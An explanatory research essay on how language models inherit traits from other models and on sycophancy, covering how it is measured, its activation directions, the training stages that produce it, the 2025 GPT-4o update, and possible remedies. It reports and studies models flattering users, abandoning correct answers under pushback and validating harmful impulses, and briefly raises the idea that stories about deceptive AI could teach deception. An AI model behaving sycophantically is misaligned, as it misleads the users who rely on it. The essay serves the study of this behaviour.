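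Transfer between different models was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Students trained on probabilities had no consistent advantage if they shared the teacher's base model. This transfer is easier to explain than transfer through text, because a teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts, and the student can learn that directly. Excluding animal names from the loss removed most of the transfer.

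Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all of a small model's weights, which contradicts the claim that the effect depends on adapters. Nearly all of this evidence concerns preferences for animals, trees or colors, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student had become worse at predicting text. It is too early to say how much commercial models inherit this way. But someone who finds nothing suspicious in a model's fine-tuning data can't conclude that the model inherited nothing from whatever wrote the data.

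### Goblins, wrong names and writing about AI

Models can also inherit traits through text in much more obvious ways. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

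OpenAI traced much of this to "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Nerdy replies were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward used to train this personality scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same task. During training, the habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy instructions, where it grew by nearly the same proportion.

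The explanation so far is developmental, but for GPT-5.5 it is also partly historical. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favors a habit, the model shows the habit more often, and its outputs then become training examples.

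This account is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining GPT-5.5 without those examples. GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the old reward may have taught it the habit directly. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 inherited weights from an earlier model, which could also have passed on the habit. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. If the habit fades in later models, the two changes together will have worked, but nobody will know which mattered more.

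Some models also give the wrong answer when asked who made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed at some point to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to test models' sense of identity. When models named the wrong company, it was usually Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists related mistakes, such as claiming another model's abilities or sending users to another model's documentation.

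A model that wrongly says OpenAI made it may have been distilled from an OpenAI model, or it may have learned the answer from web text. The web contains many conversations with ChatGPT and articles about it, so a model trained to predict text may give "OpenAI" a high probability whenever an AI assistant introduces itself. We would need other evidence, such as records of the training data, to support a claim of distillation.

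Writing about AI could also affect how later models behave, even if no AI wrote it. If stories often portray AI systems deceiving their makers, a model trained on them might be more likely to deceive people when its prompt says that it is an AI. Tang and colleagues showed that descriptive text can create a preference. They fine-tuned some of their teacher models on invented documents that described bears as people's favorite animal, and those models became more likely to name bears as a favorite. But these documents were about people's tastes, and fine-tuning gives a small collection of documents far more influence than it would have in pre-training. A more direct test would be to remove stories about deceptive AI from the pre-training data, as Misra and Mahowald did with phrases like "a beautiful five days".

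### Where a family tree misleads

In a simple family tree, each model has one parent. Merged models have more than one, so Laufer and colleagues had to leave them out to keep their trees simple. They suggest that if merging becomes more common, almost all the models on Hugging Face could end up in a single connected network. Distillation causes a similar problem, because a tree may show only one of a model's two sources. If a developer fine-tunes Qwen on replies from Claude, the new model would be a child of Qwen on Hugging Face, but a tree based on outputs might put it closer to Claude.

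Biologists have the same difficulty with bacteria, which can pick up genes from unrelated species, so they sometimes draw a network instead of a tree. A network would suit models too, especially if it used different arrows for weights, outputs and text.

Models also pass on traits that they acquired during training. A habit that one model learned from rewards can reach the next model within months, whereas a gull that has incubated black eggs doesn't hatch chicks that respond to black shells. If we treat one set of weights as the individual, this inheritance resembles Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals inherit traits their parents acquired in life.

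Developers also choose many of the changes. Mutations in animals arise whether or not they would be useful, but a developer who receives complaints about a habit will try to train it away. Other developers may do the same, so unrelated models can quickly lose a habit that their ancestors had. This makes it harder to infer a habit's history the way biologists traced eggshell removal to an ancestor of the gulls and terns. They favored the explanation with the fewest changes, which works well only if changes are rare. Changing a language model may take only an afternoon of fine-tuning, so the history with the fewest changes is less likely to be the right one.

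### Related models are not independent evidence

Shared ancestry also affects how much evidence a comparison of models provides. Suppose a researcher tests 20 models and finds some behavior in 15 of them. If 12 of those 15 are fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, all 12 may have inherited the behavior from that model, so the behavior may have arisen independently only four times.

The same problem can create misleading correlations. Imagine four models from two families, tested to see whether fine-tuning on more computer code goes with better scores in logic:

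| Model | Code in fine-tuning data | Logic score |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, first model | 10% | 41 |
| Family A, second model | 12% | 40 |
| Family B, first model | 30% | 60 |
| Family B, second model | 32% | 59 |

The correlation of 0.99 comes entirely from the difference between the families, which may have many other causes, such as a better base model. Within each family, the model with more code scored slightly lower, so the correlation is not strong evidence that code helps.

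In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a correction for this problem in comparisons of species. His method replaces the values for each species with differences between neighbors in the tree, which he called contrasts:

contrast = (x₁ − x₂) / √(v₁ + v₂).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the values of a trait in two neighboring species, and v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the branches from their common ancestor to each, measured by the change expected along each branch. The difference arose after the two species split, so it is independent of changes elsewhere in the tree. The method then estimates the ancestor's value, treats the ancestor as a species, and continues toward the root.

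With n species, this gives n − 1 contrasts. The four models above give three contrasts, two suggesting that code slightly lowers the score and one suggesting that code raises it. This is very little evidence either way. Biologists also use regression methods that keep the original values but account for close relatives deviating from the general trend in similar ways.

These corrections require a tree with known branch lengths, and Felsenstein's version assumes that traits drift at random. For language models, the tree is often incomplete, and the siblings on Hugging Face clearly didn't drift at random. Yax and colleagues used a simpler precaution when predicting models' benchmark scores from the distances between models. They fitted the predictor to every family except one, then tested it on the family they had left out. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68.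 If they had tested it on relatives of the models used for fitting, a high correlation might have meant only that models in the same family get similar scores.

Leaving out a model family doesn't remove every connection between models, because models with separate weights may still have learned from the same web pages. Controlled training runs avoid this problem. When those runs would cost too much, researchers can report how many separate families show a behavior, as well as how many models do.

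## One behavior explained four ways: sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise users at the expense of accuracy. If a user thinks 18 − 12 is 5, a sycophantic model might accept the wrong answer, call the user brilliant, or both. Researchers have at least partly answered all four of Tinbergen's questions about sycophancy: how it works inside a model, where in training it comes from, why users like it and, less thoroughly, whether models get it from earlier models.

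### Measuring sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants in four ways. They asked for feedback on a text and said they liked or disliked it. When an assistant answered a question correctly, they replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They suggested a wrong answer while asking a question. They also asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants were sycophantic in all four tests. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

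Later tests often include only questions that the model gets right without a suggested answer, because deferring may be reasonable when the model can't answer correctly on its own. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also requires the model to stay correct when the answer options are reordered.

Recently measured rates of sycophancy vary widely. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations across 390 scenarios. The share of scenarios in which a model was sycophantic ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found rates from 12% to 100% among 13 small open models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's replies agreed with misinformation from the user, but the researchers did not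 first check whether the model knew the right answers.

These figures come from different tests, so they can't show whether sycophancy is rising or falling. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) counted five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticized researchers for not testing whether people perceive models' replies as sycophantic.

Counting changed answers can mislead too. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five lineages. They measured the model's lead, which is the logarithm of the probability of its own answer minus that of the wrong answer the user suggests. The effect of the suggestion is

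push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion.

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2 on each of two models. The first model's original answer has a lead of 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as the suggested one, so the model switches. The second model's original answer has a lead of 4, which makes it about 55 times as probable, so the model doesn't switch. The suggestion moved both models by the same amount, even though the second looks more resistant.

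Yao and colleagues found that post-training (all training after pre-training) typically multiplied the lead by 2 to 20. A finished chatbot can therefore change its answers less often than the pre-trained model it came from, even if it gives the user's opinion just as much weight.

### Mechanism: separate directions for agreement and praise

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to find one. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to show its opposite, and a second model picks out the replies that clearly do so. The vector is

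persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations with its opposite.

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait.

But a single vector for sycophancy can combine several behaviors. Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement (agreeing with a user who is right) and exaggerated praise. They used sums and simple facts that the models knew, and varied whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise.

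In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. So the model at first represents agreement in general, and only distinguishes the two kinds in later layers. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

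Steering confirmed that the behaviors can change separately. When the researchers added the direction for sycophantic agreement, that behavior changed by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while genuine agreement and praise changed by about 1 point at most. The behaviors separated less cleanly in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering with the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points but also changed another behavior by 7.9. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a single sycophancy vector can still work because it overlaps with the directions for both agreement and praise.

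Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, propose dividing sycophancy differently, into three modes. A classifier given only the replies identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the activations from layer 14 onward.

There is fairly strong evidence that "sycophancy" covers several mechanisms, at least in the open models researchers have tested. The evidence about what each direction represents is weaker. Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ in whether the user's claim is true, so part of the difference between their directions may reflect truth in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. A direction also shows where researchers can intervene in a model, but not how the user's opinion changes the answer.

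### Development: which stage of training?

According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pre-trained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased this tendency nor removed it.

Sharma and colleagues also concluded that the human preferences expressed in feedback were probably part of the cause. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But people also preferred truthful replies, and no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6%. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies with the preference model used to train Claude 2, some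 forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Many later papers treated preference training as the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models. The table shows the results for OLMo 3 7B. The model's developers first fine-tuned it on example replies, then trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally used reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check.

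| Sycophancy test | After pre-training | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer after rebuttals | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three families and three tests, models that had learned only from example replies were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with opinions came in the final stage, whose rewards did not depend on whether anyone liked the reply.

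Yao and colleagues distinguish two behaviors with different origins. One is deferring to a claim included with the question. Every pre-trained model did this, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. They also compared the effects of pairs of suggestions, such as a professor's statement and a bare mention of an option. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the same suggestion had the stronger effect on both the finished model and the pre-trained model it came from.

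The other behavior is giving up an answer when the user objects. Most pre-trained models kept their answers when the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its pre-trained ancestor. The effect was bigger when the user named a wrong answer. Post-trained models switched to the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when the user included "I think the answer is B" with the question, and on 61% to 100% when the user said it after they had answered.

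This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since Perez and colleagues had measured only agreement with opinions stated in the prompt. It doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Yang and colleagues' pre-trained models often abandoned correct answers too. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that included arguments and citations, and had the models answer in free text, which may account for some of the difference.

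A model can also represent sycophancy long before it behaves sycophantically. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a working sycophancy vector from OLMo 3 after 0.22% of its pre-training, and vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished model. Post-training therefore doesn't have to create the trait from scratch.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

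OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable replies, so they probably made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI's tests did not catch this. The automated test results looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to go ahead because of the positive signals from users.

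By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's explanation is more reliable than an outsider's would be because the company has internal records, and it had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake. But it called the explanation an early assessment, it made several changes at once, and it doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward. We know that the update as a whole made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but not how much the user ratings contributed.

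### Function: does being liked keep it going?

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, so it was not the designers' purpose in this case. It could still have a function in one of the other senses, by earning reward in training or by helping to keep a model in use.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when rewards increase agreement with false beliefs. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies earn one reward and all corrections earn another. Ideal training then gives

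new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap).

Here the reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and the reward gap is 1. After training, it will agree about 40% of the time with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 2. If the model never agreed before training, the odds would stay at zero. They found in experiments that such reward gaps are common.

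Sycophancy can also increase when the training data doesn't favor agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied the same preference-training stage of OLMo 3 and found that the share of correct answers the model gave up after a challenge rose from 12% to 32%. Yet only 5.9% of the preferred replies in the data agreed with a view the user had expressed, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When just one reply in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred reply only 10.6% of the time.

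So this training slightly discouraged open agreement but still made the model more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues trace much of the increase to half of the pairs, for which OLMo 3's developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the preferred replies and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected ones. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. OLMo 3 apparently became more sycophantic as a by-product of becoming more like the large model, not because the training rewarded agreement.

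Deferring to a claim in the prompt may be partly a by-product of predicting text. In Yao and colleagues' tests, merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. A general tendency to reuse earlier text, as in the loop of ampersands, would produce some of this deference even if pleasing users brought no benefit.

There is better evidence that users like sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared people's responses to sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI advice about conflicts with others. In two studies, people who used the sycophantic AI rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps because the sycophantic AI mentioned the other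 person and their perspective less often.

This explains why sycophancy is popular. It explains why sycophancy persists only if popularity also affects which models developers keep. The GPT-4o update is evidence that it can, since OpenAI released the update partly because test users liked it. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so popularity in a short trial wasn't enough to keep it in use. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

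Users' later protests are harder to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days, after many users objected. Users' attachment therefore kept GPT-4o available longer. But the protests don't show that people wanted the sycophancy itself, because they were defending a whole model, with a familiar tone and way of writing, and OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier.

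The case for persistence is therefore much weaker than the case for popularity. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but didn't record whether they did. A stronger test, which only companies could run, would offer customers models that differ only in how readily they agree. It would then track for months which customers leave and which version the developer keeps.

### History: inherited or acquired again?

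A new chatbot could be sycophantic because its ancestors were, or because its own training produced the behavior independently. The two Llama descendants that Yao and colleagues tested show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 both started from the same pre-trained Llama model. When a user objected without giving a reason, that model mostly kept its answers, while both descendants abandoned theirs more often.

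Neither is likely to have inherited this behavior through the weights, since their parent mostly lacked it. They may have acquired it independently from similar training or inherited it through text. Yang and colleagues note that larger commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data for the open models they studied. Because those commercial models had already gone through preference training, the researchers could not rule out that human preferences indirectly influenced the example replies.

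Blank and colleagues showed that a model can acquire sycophancy from other models' outputs. They trained 15 students from the same OLMo 3 checkpoint, each with a different pair of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Some of the teachers were Qwen and Llama models, so the transfer was strong even without shared weights, unlike most transfer through numbers.

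But this answer is the weakest of the four. A demonstration that inheritance can happen doesn't show how often it does, and no study has distinguished inherited sycophancy from newly acquired sycophancy in successive versions of a commercial chatbot. To do so, a developer would have to train two successors with the same rewards and remove earlier assistants' text from the training data of one.

### What each answer suggests doing

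Each explanation points to a different way of reducing sycophancy:

| Question | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | Subtract a sycophancy direction from the activations | In Yang and colleagues' small test, sycophancy fell clearly in one of three models |
| **Mechanism** | Tell the model to put accuracy first | In *FIGS*, models became less sycophantic but more often failed to validate users when they should have |
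| **Development** | Filter the training data | Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspect examples without reducing sycophancy |
| **Function: reward** | Change the reward | Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty for agreement can stop it from increasing in idealized training |
| **Function: staying in use** | Change what developers gain from a release | OpenAI promised to block releases over behavior problems, with no test yet of the effect |
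| **History** | Use different teacher models | Blank and colleagues got less sycophantic students from a varied pool of teachers than from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B |

Altering activations is the quickest remedy to try because it requires no retraining. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, also reduce sycophancy. The best of them had 68% of the effect of a sycophancy-specific vector in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model. But a vector that covers too much could also suppress genuine agreement, and one for agreement may leave praise unchanged. Instructions have a similar problem. In *FIGS*, telling eight models to prioritize accuracy made seven of them fail more often to give appropriate validation.

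Filtering failed because the source of the sycophancy was spread through the data. Filtering out 30,000 examples had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%. For sycophancy, a random 75,000 of the pairs written by the two Qwen models were enough to reproduce the full effect. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies worked much better and reduced the rate from 35% to 0.6%. But this trains a model to prefer the tiny model's worse replies, so it is useful only as an experiment. Adding examples can also help. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on simple artificial examples reduced sycophancy.

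Some practical evidence supports changing the reward. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy with a penalty based on a model's activations. The GPT-4o rollback also worked, but it undid every change in the update, so we can't tell whether removing the thumbs-up reward alone would have been enough.

The incentive explanation is the hardest to test. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when trials with users look good. This rule should help if sycophancy persists because users reward it, since popularity would no longer decide whether a model is released. If each new model instead learns sycophancy again from its data, the rule will block some bad releases but won't remove the cause.

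### A dispute that dissolves and one that remains

Yang and colleagues argue that if sycophancy mostly arises before preference training, human preferences may be less to blame than developers' choices of data. This need not conflict with the evidence that people prefer agreeable replies, because the stage at which a behavior appears is a question of development, and whether its appeal leads developers to keep it is a question of function. Developers may choose example replies, or the models that write them, because people like the results, so sycophancy could appear before preference training and still persist because of people's preferences. Measuring sycophancy at more checkpoints can't show whether those preferences are why it persists.

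Separating the four questions doesn't resolve the disagreement about OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised the rate at which the model gave up correct answers by only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. Blank and colleagues found an increase of about 20 points. Both teams asked about development and tested the same training stage of the same model.

Their tests differed, though. Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, with increasingly forceful rebuttals. Blank and colleagues used short challenges to multiple-choice answers, on questions that every model in their study had answered correctly. The model may have often given in to the forceful rebuttals even before preference training, leaving less room for an increase. Running both sets of challenges on the same questions at both checkpoints would test this. The teams agree that Tülu 3's original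 preference training slightly reduced sycophancy, so the effect of preference training may depend on the training recipe as well as the test.
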